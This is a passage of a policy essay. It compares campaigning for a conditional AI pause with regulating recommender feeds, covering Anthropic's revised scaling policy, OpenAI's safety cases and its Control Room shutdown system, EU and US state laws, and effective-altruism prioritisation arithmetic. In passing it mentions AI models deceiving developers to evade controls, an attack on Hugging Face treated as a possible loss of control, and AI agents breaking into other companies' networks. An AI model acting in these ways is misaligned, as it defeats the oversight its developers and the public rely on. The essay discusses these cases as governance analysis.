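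One reply at the time was that governments would be far too late if they waited for the trigger before negotiating, because nuclear arms talks take years to begin and three or four more to produce a treaty. This is a good reason to start negotiations early, but it doesn't settle whether the halt itself should wait.

A more damaging reply is that the trigger may fail. The people who choose it may set it too high, testers may not notice that a model has reached it, or the company may drop it as a model gets close. In 2023 nobody could check whether these things would happen. Since then, the company that wrote the first such policy has revised it repeatedly.

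### Anthropic's revised triggers

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was in effect a self-imposed conditional pause. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

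Autonomous replication, the example from the 2023 debate, was the first trigger to be dropped. In October 2024, after about a year, Anthropic replaced this cautious trigger with a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would require further tests and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically require stricter safeguards. Anthropic had concluded, perhaps rightly, that replication at the levels it first considered didn't justify the stricter standard.

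Another trigger was a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If a model had this ability, the company would have had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk from models with aims of their own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not have it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy with one that did not include this trigger.

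In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a single, higher threshold for automated research, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. The new policy also drops the commitment to pause. Firstpost quotes the company as confirming that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause the scaling" of new models. (Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did much of the work that the old trigger would have required.)

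Anthropic says it made the change because pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since doing so would require expensive safeguards or a halt. A footnote also contained an escape clause, which Anthropic widened in 2024 so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund were unhappy about the revision at first but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi also appreciates the honesty but concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments.

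Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two cases. The first is when it has or will soon have a model above the new threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will delay until it can match those measures. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision. When they rely heavily on a comparison with competitors' risks, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that elects some of the directors. Anthropic has kept editing the policy, which reached version 3.4 on 8 July.

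All three failures that the critics predicted have therefore occurred or come close. This is strong evidence against voluntary pauses, but weaker evidence against a conditional pause in law, because a statute would also bind a company's domestic competitors and no company could repeal it in two weeks. But a law wouldn't make Opus 4.6 easier to assess. Legislators could require the developer to prove that its model is below the threshold, so that an unclear result counts as crossing it. Anthropic's own policy had required this kind of case since 2024, but Anthropic itself judged whether the case was good enough.

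### OpenAI's safety cases

Under the guidelines OpenAI proposed on 28 September 2026, a company would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model had scored on a test. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

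*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The training team writes the case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers an urgent safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If somebody finds a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

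OpenAI seems to have put much of this into practice. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to release. It also built a system called Control Room, which The Insider describes in a Russian report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, and operators can stop a model within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks the models' requests until it works again, though so far this applies only in frontier research.

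OpenAI estimates that this kind of monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Careless competitors can avoid this extra computing, which is why OpenAI wants common standards.

These procedures would more reliably catch a model that is misbehaving now than one that is becoming too capable. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. thezvi thinks carrying out the whole list would be a vast improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give a veto to the board and technical staff. Everyone who now holds a veto works for OpenAI. The company resumed training on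 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, with its models cut off from the internet.

The capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November would fill part of the gap, but perplexity, one of the measures behind them, is weak. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories. The scores also don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without crossing a threshold. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

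The main differences between the versions concern who decides and how a halt ends:

| Version | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | What allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 argument | A model passes a set share of dangerous tasks | Regulators, using standard tests | Further gains in capability | Evidence that the risk won't arise |
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | A model reaches a threshold without the required safeguards | Anthropic | Training and deployment | The required safeguards |
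| Anthropic's policy since then | A model above the new threshold lacks a strong safety argument, and Anthropic has a clear lead | Anthropic | Development and deployment, as needed | A strong argument, or loss of the lead |
| OpenAI's September guidelines | No approved safety case, or an urgent alert that nobody answers | OpenAI's senior leaders, or software in the case of alerts | Reinforcement learning runs | An approved safety case |
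| Amodei's November proposal | Capabilities pass set limits without matching safeguards | Public authorities | Training or deployment | Matching safeguards |

### What the law requires now

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which PauseAI would forbid training, is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but this wouldn't stop a company in California from training another. The act also bans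 particular uses of AI, such as social scoring, but The Next Web notes that none of these bans limits a system's capabilities.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

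The definition of such an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. Another clause, on models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, might still have covered the attack, but OpenAI's lawyers would have had a lot of room to dispute that.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties resemble California's, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a repeated violation can bring a $3 million penalty. Illinois has also added a transparency law, SB 315. According to Williams and Freund, frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules. The American laws therefore largely hold a company to a document it wrote itself. California's law lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the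 new version and its reasons. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for legal compliance, so its February revision did not automatically change what California can enforce.

Coverage of models that developers use internally is another weak point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under California and EU law, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

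The only federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI presented its agreements with the four outside evaluators as part of keeping its commitments.

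Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission has had its powers over these models for only a few months, and the first fine under the Digital Services Act took more than two years. The most visible American actions have come from state attorneys general. Fifteen of them demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards, which would be a conditional pause. In his motion, he treats ChatGPT as an unacceptably risky product and says that OpenAI's leaders have practically asked the government to restrain them. thezvi doesn't know whether the case has merit, and some lawyers may object that such an order would violate free speech rights.

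### Anthropic's 2024 case and the pause advocates' answer

Anthropic argued for laws like these before any American state had one. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to take safety precautions and made them liable for catastrophic harm. Anthropic had asked for amendments, and legislators accepted many of them. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. It wrote that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

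A month later, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* called instead for simple, narrow rules that would require developers to be open about their safety policies and give them incentives to make those policies good. It argued that regulation was urgent because AI was improving quickly. On a test of real programming problems, the best score had risen from 1.96 per cent in October 2023 to 49 per cent a year later.

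In a later essay, Amodei argues more generally for starting with light rules because regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. Disclosure at least provides some of the missing information. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer a federal law but that the development of powerful AI wouldn't stop while Washington tried to agree on one.

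Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this position, because it earns its money by selling access to frontier models and a pause would stop it from improving them. A duty to publish a safety framework is also a small burden for a company that already has one. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look at which duties developers accept. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). But OpenAI wants the United States to lead work on international safety standards, and these would not automatically create licensing, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards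 For Frontier AI*.

Pause advocates answer that targeted rules legitimise continued scaling. A law on how to train the next model implies that the company may train it. A company that passes an audit can show the certificate to worried ministers, who can then tell voters that they have dealt with the problem. Advocates also object that companies help write the thresholds. The history of SB 1047 and the use of company frameworks as the basis for law support that objection. Anthropic's revision supports the broader claim that targeted rules legitimise scaling, because the company withdrew its promise to pause while the new laws went on treating frontier training as lawful.

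But a pause would also need much of what these rules create. Officials can't stop a dangerous training run they don't know about, and they can't decide when it may resume without people who know how to test a model. A transparency law begins to build both kinds of knowledge, but unless the law also says when a run must stop, the company makes that decision. An advocate who accepts narrower rules as a first step could therefore insist that the first bill give a public authority the power to halt a run, even if the threshold for using it is high. Legislators can lower the threshold later, but adding the power later means repeating the whole argument against companies that will by then have complied with the weaker law for years.

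## The criteria advocates use to rank the two

Two advocates can agree about what a pause and a feed law would achieve and still disagree about which to demand first, because they judge by different criteria. Many take their criteria from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with limited time and money. Its standard method compares problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. People who work on AI usually add other criteria, such as whether the harm is reversible.

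### The formula and its units

Scale is how large a problem is, tractability is how far extra effort would reduce it, and neglectedness is how little effort it already gets. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, uses a version in which each criterion is a ratio:

| Criterion | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Scale | good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved |
| Tractability | percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources |
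| Neglectedness | percentage increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources |

When someone multiplies the three ratios, "percentage of the problem solved" cancels, because it is below the line in scale and above it in tractability. "Percentage increase in resources" cancels in the same way, which leaves:

scale × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra unit of resources

The result is the value of marginal effort, meaning the next person or dollar on top of what others already contribute.

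Suppose humanity loses a million years of healthy life to a problem every year, and 100 people work on it. Solving 1 per cent of the problem would save 10,000 healthy years annually. If doubling the effort would solve half the problem, a 1 per cent increase in effort would solve about 0.5 per cent. One more person is a 1 per cent increase, so that person would save 10,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 5,000 healthy years annually. If 10,000 people already worked on the problem and the other figures stayed the same, the extra person would save only 50.

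The formula suits problems that shrink gradually, but legislators either pass a pause or don't. The first thousand letters to a senator may achieve nothing while the next thousand change a vote. An advocate can still use the formula by counting a higher chance of success as part of the problem solved, but then has to guess how close the vote is. The formula also leaves out opponents. Platforms and AI companies spend money against laws they dislike, and a growing campaign may provoke them to spend more.

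Scale usually favours a pause, even for an advocate who thinks extinction fairly unlikely, because extinction would be far worse than any harm from a recommender feed. Tractability tends to favour rules on recommenders, since one country can regulate its own feeds without a treaty and several governments have already started.

Neglectedness is harder to judge, because either measure can look neglected if an advocate defines it narrowly enough. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes call campaigning for a pause badly neglected, because PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 since 2023 while organising in more than 15 countries. But that figure covers only one group. The Future of Life Institute, MIRI and ControlAI have also campaigned for a halt or a ban, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Feeds get much more attention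 from parents, journalists, regulators and lawyers, though few of those people work on better ways to rank posts.

### What advocates add to the formula

A harm is irreversible if people could not recover from it. This criterion favours a pause, because nobody can correct a policy after extinction, whereas a legislature can rewrite a failed law on social media feeds. Smaller harms, such as a lost adolescence or deaths in a massacre, can be permanent too, but advocates who use this criterion usually mean that society as a whole would lose its chance to recover. They should also apply it to the remedy, since Belrose feared that the power needed to enforce a global pause would become permanent.

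Urgency is how much would be lost by waiting. If a harm happens every day, a year's delay allows another year of harm, but the campaign can still succeed afterwards. If a harm has a deadline, a year's delay can make it too late to prevent the harm. Urgency therefore favours a pause for people who expect superintelligence soon, and recommender rules for people who expect it in 2060, because children are already using the feeds.

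A measure is sufficient if its complete success would prevent the worst outcome. This criterion favours a pause over both kinds of targeted regulation. No change to a video feed will stop an AI system that resists control, and a company can pass every audit and still build such a system. A pause could prevent the worst outcome, at least if it also covered algorithms, chips and other countries. But sufficiency can mislead when used alone, because it ignores how likely a measure is to be adopted. A measure that is certain to lower a 10 per cent risk to 9 per cent reduces it by one percentage point, while a measure that would eliminate the risk but has a 1 in 200 chance of adoption reduces it by only 0.05 of a point on average.

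Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action would do more good than harm. A policy with a 55 per cent chance of doing some good and a 45 per cent chance of doing equal harm has only a tenth of the expected value of one that is certain to do that good. Sign uncertainty weakens the case for a partial pause, for the reasons Belrose and Karnofsky gave, and for any untested redesign of a feed. It favours disclosure requirements, which help people find out which bolder measures would work and are less likely to backfire.

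Personal fit is how well a person or group suits the work, and it can favour either measure. A consumer lawyer in Brussels will probably achieve more on regulating feeds than on a chip treaty. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of PauseAI US's conference in Washington, describes an organiser who followed up with his representative's office for weeks until he persuaded them. Someone with such patience may help a pause campaign more than another policy analyst would.

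### Vendrov and Nixon's scores

Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), applied the formula to the problem of aligning recommender systems, by which they mean bringing them closer to what users value, such as what users would choose with more information and more time to think. They mention regulation as one of several ways to do this, along with research, better interfaces and media pressure. Their scores therefore rank the problem, and an advocate can't use them to judge a particular law.

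Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on the services, which adds up to 100 million years of human life every year. If better recommendations would improve that time by 1 per cent, people are losing a million QALYs a year to the present ones. A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is one year of life in full health. They guessed that fewer than 100 people worked on the problem full-time, and that about 100 more could solve a large fraction of it within a few years. The example of 5,000 healthy years uses these figures and takes "a large fraction" to be half.

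But their main argument concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Recommender systems and AGI share several technical problems, such as learning what people want from imperfect feedback and withstanding manipulation. Spies and advertisers constantly attack the large platforms, so a platform offers a harder test than a laboratory could. It also has billions of users, so researchers find out quickly whether an idea works.

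80,000 Hours had estimated that doubling the effort on AI risk would reduce the risk by about 1 per cent. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommender systems would solve 1 to 10 per cent of the alignment problem for AGI, so they credited the work with reducing AI risk by 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. They then converted everything into 80,000 Hours' points:

| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability (tractability) | Total |
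|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned recommender systems | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| AI risk, to the extent that recommender work reduces it | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |

The points are logarithmic, so adding them multiplies the underlying quantities. A million QALYs score 8 and three billion score 15, so each point represents a factor of about 3.2. The totals differ by three points, which means the work would do roughly 30 times as much good through its effect on AI risk as through better feeds. For comparison, 80,000 Hours gave climate change 20 and risks from AI 27.

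The score in the bottom row looks slightly too high. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a 1 per cent reduction scores 4 for solvability. A reduction 10 to 100 times smaller should score 2 to 4 points less, leaving 0 to 2 for solvability and a total of 21 to 25. The estimate of neglectedness is also out of date. 80,000 Hours estimated all spending on AI risk at $10 million a year in 2017, whereas Kairos, a single organisation that develops talent for the field, recently raised $50 million for two years.

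Vendrov had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". Vendrov and Nixon thought there was a roughly 30 per cent chance that their model of the problem was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis. They also thought the million QALYs could easily be 100 times too high or too low. An error that large would change the total by four points, more than the gap between the rows.

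### Disputes over the sign of a change

A critic commented that Vendrov and Nixon hadn't shown a clear problem. Of the four sources they cited for the harm, two were news articles, one seemed to be a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the last was about phones and might have applied equally to email. The critic argued that without a specific fault to correct, nobody could tell whether a given change would help, so the expected value was low. The critic also asked why altruists should do better than the companies' own engineers unless the companies' incentives were causing a definite harm.

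Vendrov accepted the point about evidence, and he and Nixon added a note to the essay in October 2021. But he thought some changes would be hugely positive in most cases, even if recommender systems caused no particular problem. His examples were ranking by what users would endorse after reflection, letting users describe what they want in ordinary language, and opening the systems to researchers.

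The critic described how each could go wrong. A company might collect too few considered judgements, and its software might then recommend posts that encourage suicide because it had learned that encouraging people is good. When asked, people might disown all their "unvirtuous" fun and then find the service unbearable. They might use a search box to ask for proof that their opponents are terrible. Outside researchers would certainly find biases, and the scandal might force a company to drop a useful system. The critic had no evidence that any of these would happen, only that Vendrov couldn't rule them out.

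Experiments on live feeds have since settled part of this dispute. Moving hostile posts down seems to make people slightly less hostile. Researchers know much less about the effects of ranking by reflection, but Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed it again. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith describes the design as aiming to show users what they would endorse having seen days or weeks later. The usual account is that a recommender system estimates people's preferences and uses them to recommend things that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) conclude in *Like It or Not* that such systems lack a coherent normative foundation. If a law required platforms to serve "user values", a court would have to resolve this problem.

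The critic and Vendrov also disagreed about whether work on recommender systems teaches much about AGI. The critic thought the core difficulty of alignment was a system that makes plans in new situations, whereas a recommender system mostly repeats what worked before. Vendrov replied that some recommender systems use reinforcement learning and can take complex new sequences of actions. In 2026, researchers interested in AI systems that plan can study agents directly, including some that have broken into other companies' networks. The technical reason for starting with recommender platforms is therefore weaker, though they still offer unusually rich human feedback.

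### Ranking recommender alignment first

Around 2020, a researcher in Lausanne, Switzerland, argued that aligning today's algorithms should come before every other cause, whether or not one worries about AGI. The researcher started from the claims that most human work is handling information and that YouTube's algorithm influences the flow of information more than any other algorithm. YouTube's two billion users watched a billion hours a day, and recommendations accounted for 70 per cent of that time.

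Nearly every other cause depends on what people know, so better recommendations would help all of them. Measles, for example, killed 140,000 people in 2018 even though a vaccine exists. If better information had prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would have saved 14,000 lives. The researcher also expected an aligned algorithm to help people think in probabilities, find effective charities and learn about the suffering of farm animals. Work on present systems would attract scientists and politicians who dismiss talk of superintelligence and give them practice for the harder problem.

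Readers raised two good objections. The first was that the argument shows the problem is important but doesn't compare it with other causes, which it must do to rank the problem first. The researcher replied that the problem's scale was at least equal to that of any other cause, because it affects them all, but admitted that its tractability was harder to estimate. The second objection was that the same reasoning would also rank schools or the English language above every other cause.

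The other objection was that "aligned" here seemed to mean aligned with effective altruists. The average meat-eater probably doesn't want videos about slaughterhouses, and socialists or libertarians could just as easily claim that a good algorithm would spread their ideas. One reader said YouTube was already moving towards mainstream content, so further work on its recommendations might hide unusual subjects such as extinction. This gives advocates of recommender rules a reason to ask for limits on harmful design, or for rules that let users choose how videos are ranked, rather than asking a government or a company to decide what people should watch.

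### Recommender systems as a risk amplifier

*Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs* makes a narrower argument connecting feeds to extinction. It calls recommender systems an existential risk amplifier, meaning that they could make another danger worse, though they wouldn't kill everyone themselves. Bad recommendations leave the public poorly informed, the public then gets misinformed politicians, and those politicians make catastrophic decisions about advanced AI. On this view, a feed law would deserve a high priority even for someone who cares only about extinction.

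The first link, from recommendations to poor information, has some support. Rankings that reward engagement can favour divisive posts and, according to the essay, bury important ones. Its example is a report by the United Nations' climate panel, which it says got no visibility because the footballer Lionel Messi moved to Paris Saint-Germain at the same time. But newspapers have always given footballers more coverage than climate scientists. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested also didn't improve participants' knowledge of the news. The essay also cites a model in which polarisation arises because the internet connects people with distant strangers. If the model is right, much of the damage would remain under any ranking.

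The evidence for the second link, from the public's information to the quality of politicians, is mostly timing. Organisations that measure democracy have recorded a worldwide decline since about 2012, when social media spread. The essay concedes that a direct cause is hard to establish, and much else happened in those years. Its positive example is Taiwan, which began using digital tools for public debate after a student movement in 2014 and whose democracy has improved since. But this is only one country, and its new government and threatening neighbour may also have helped bring about the improvement.

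The last link, from misinformed politicians to bad decisions about AI, leaves out people who understand the danger and still don't act. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position at a conference in February but asked for more public support. Her request partly helps the argument, because feeds affect what voters care about, which affects what she can do. But the heads of the leading AI companies also make many of the important decisions. They know more about AI than almost anybody, and competition would still push them forward if every feed were perfect.

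The argument weakens at each step. If each of the three links passed on half of an improvement, an eighth would reach the decisions about AI. That might still be worth having when the decisions concern extinction, but so might a similar improvement from any other way of informing politicians. Briefing a minister on AI risk, for example, skips the first two links.

People who replied to the essay especially doubted tractability. One reader called good recommendation engines more important than prediction markets for helping society know things, but couldn't say whether pressuring Facebook or TikTok would be effective. The reader thought Tournesol had mature software but still struggled to attract a large audience. Another reader answered that people had once said the same about AI governance, which turned out to be much more tractable than they expected. The most practical suggestion was to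 help enforce the Digital Services Act, because the responsible team in Brussels was understaffed.

A newer version of the idea doesn't require legislation. Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026), in *Some tools for collective epistemics*, propose building AI tools that make it easier to see which claims and sources are trustworthy. They hope that honesty would then be rewarded, and that a saner society would have a better chance of handling advanced AI. Forethought, which published these designs, concedes that the challenges might still be insurmountable. The tools depend on the same later steps as a feed law, but a programmer can start building one now.

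### The ten-year condition

The amplifier essay recommends this work to people who expect superintelligence to be more than ten years away. The condition follows from the essay's argument, in which every step takes time. European lawmakers need several years to adopt new duties for platforms, and the platforms need time to comply. Voters would then have to become better informed and elect representatives.

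Recent forecasts differ on whether there is that much time. In July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032, a little over six years later. In spring 2026, a panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the institute's definition requires AGI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also suspects that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

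Neither date is a forecast of superintelligence, which could come decades after AGI, or within months if AI systems take over AI research. Someone who accepts the Metaculus date and expects a fast transition should give the amplifier argument almost no weight, while someone who accepts 2050 has time for the whole chain, even if some bills fail first. An advocate who isn't sure can multiply the argument's value by the probability of a long wait.

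In reply to people who expect superintelligence sooner, the essay argues that even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent, society would be worth improving for the 80 per cent chance that there isn't one. That is a reasonable argument for better feeds, but it relies on their ordinary benefits and no longer on any effect on extinction. An advocate who uses it has to compare those benefits directly with those of a pause.

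### Whether only a slowdown is enough

Some people reject such rankings because they think only a slowdown could prevent disaster. Karnofsky gave a version of this reasoning in *We're not ready* (2023). He saw a greater than 10 per cent risk that AI would transform society within a few years, and no realistic way to have enough protection in time if it did. He thought even decades of preparation might not be enough. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a campaigner at PauseAI US takes a harder line and expects meaningful technical safety work only after governments have halted progress in capabilities.

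In an online debate in 2025, one participant put the chance of doom without a slowdown at 95 to 97 per cent. The participant argued that nearly all possible AGI systems would be hostile, so most of those that passed a safety test would still be dangerous, just as most positive results for a rare disease can be false. If one design in 10,000 were safe, a test that was right 99 per cent of the time would pass about 100 dangerous designs for each safe one, and a design that passed would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being safe.

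The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that only one in 10,000 designs is safe. Developers train a model towards behaviour they want rather than choosing a design at random. If training makes half of the resulting models safe, about 99 per cent of the models that pass the same test are safe. The comparison with rare diseases can't show how well training works, which is the main point in dispute.

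The main answer to these campaigners was that the chance of doom without a slowdown is below 100 per cent, so people can still lower it. A researcher who finds a way to detect deception in models, or an engineer who protects a company's weights from theft, reduces the risk if development continues and makes a pause more useful if one comes. On this view, most of these people shouldn't switch to campaigning for a slowdown, because their work is valuable in both cases. The same argument supports most rules for frontier developers. It is much weaker for recommender rules, since they affect extinction risk only through the amplifier's three links.

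PauseCon's talking points said that PauseAI US would "cautiously support some technical safety work". A commenter on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* called this attitude insane. The commenter argued that individuals can't stop AI by leaving safety research, because plenty of people who see no danger will carry on and computers keep getting cheaper. In the commenter's view, only an international agreement could stop AI, and anyone who can make progress on alignment in the meantime should do so. The essay's writer, who works at MIRI, replied that he supports many kinds of alignment research, but that some work under that label, such as attempts to automate AI research, mainly makes AI more capable.

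### The argument over endorsing PauseAI

The 2025 debate began with the challenge that either everyone in AI safety who wants a slowdown should publicly support PauseAI, or the idea of a pause is more popular than the organisation and somebody should fix that.

Many participants objected to details of PauseAI's proposals. Its website suggested that governments might have to approve training runs above a billion parameters, and one participant pointed out that he could train a model that size himself. Many models had already passed its limit on MMLU scores without doing harm. Others thought PauseAI exaggerated some risks, or feared that opponents would cite their support for a pause to attack every more modest bill they backed. One supporter admitted that a protest felt less prestigious than a policy report.

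Several participants objected to the timing or form of a pause. One doubted that a pause in 2025 was clearly good, because that year's models posed no existential risk, and thought it would be harmful if only the more responsible companies stopped. Another feared that a public ban would move frontier research into secret military programmes that no treaty could control. A supporter replied that secrecy would be welcome, since small groups that can't publish, raise money or hire freely would progress far more slowly than today's industry.

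Da Rui and Fournes partly answer this by distinguishing PauseAI's goal from its slogan. They say the goal is to prevent catastrophe and PauseAI would back a better measure if one appeared, but a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They also agree that a unilateral pause is not a long-term solution. An expert can therefore support PauseAI for building a constituency without believing in a billion-parameter threshold, though journalists who ask about the threshold will still expect an answer.

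*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* suggests that the differences are smaller in practice than online. The writer agreed with the American group's platform more than he had expected. The group's volunteers asked congressional offices to support a treaty that halts frontier AI and to publicly acknowledge the risk of extinction. They also lobbied for targeted regulation, offering the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act to offices that wanted something more moderate. Some participants described the act, a bipartisan Senate bill, as solid domestic transparency regulation.

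Leahy and Gabe are more critical of people who privately want AI progress to stop but advocate only what they consider feasible, so that officials will take them seriously. They say too many safety advocates, investors and politicians reason this way. If each of them keeps quiet because a halt seems impossible, officials will rarely hear from anyone who wants one, and a halt will continue to seem impossible.

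That criticism applies to someone who thinks a pause would be the best policy and stays silent only because it is unlikely to pass, but not to someone who expects the version governments would adopt to do harm. The second person has a reason to oppose a pause openly, and can explain which changes to the proposal would remove that reason.

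## A worked comparison with numbers

Scale and tractability are easier to argue about with numbers. The inputs to the illustrative calculation below are assumptions, and an advocate with different opinions could reverse the result by changing a few of them.

Suppose a campaign group can spend one employee's year on either demand. If she works on a pause, she raises the chance that governments adopt an effective one by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. An effective pause would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The expected gain, which is the average over all the ways things could turn out, is:

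0.0001 × 0.05 × 8 billion = 40,000 lives

Her year will almost certainly save nobody, but it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing about a successful pause, which would prevent 400 million deaths on average.

If she works on a recommender rule instead, she raises the chance of an effective one by a full percentage point, because a single legislature can pass it. The rule removes 10 per cent of the harm that feeds do each year, which we can call h, and it works for T years:

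0.01 × 0.1 × h × T = 0.001 × h × T

To compare the two results, she has to measure h in lives, although most of the harm from feeds isn't fatal. She could count every 40 years of healthy life lost, across any number of people, as one life-equivalent. Forty years is roughly what the average person alive today has left, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

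The two gains are equal when h × T is 40 million. If the rule works for 3 years, feeds would have to do harm worth 13.3 million lives a year for the rule to match the pause. If it works for 15 years, about 2.7 million would be enough. If three billion people use these feeds, each would lose about 65 days of healthy life a year in the first case and about 13 in the second.

Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people lose a million healthy years annually, which equals only 25,000 life-equivalents. Over 15 years, the rule would gain 375 life-equivalents, less than a hundredth of what the pause gains. But they also thought their estimate could easily be a hundred times too low, in which case the rule would gain 37,500, almost as much as the pause.

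### Changing one input at a time

| Change to the example | Gain from a year's work on a pause | h × T at which the rule is equally good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 lives | 40 million |
| The work adds only 0.001 points to the chance of a pause | 4,000 | 4 million |
| A pause cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5% | 4,000 | 4 million |
| A pause has only half a chance of coming in time | 20,000 | 20 million |
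| There is a 30% chance that a pause raises the risk to 15% instead | 16,000 | 16 million |
| A pause delays benefits worth 200 million lives | 20,000 | 20 million |
| The rule removes only 1% of the harm | 40,000 | 400 million |
| The rule also cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points | 40,000 | The rule is ahead even if h is zero |

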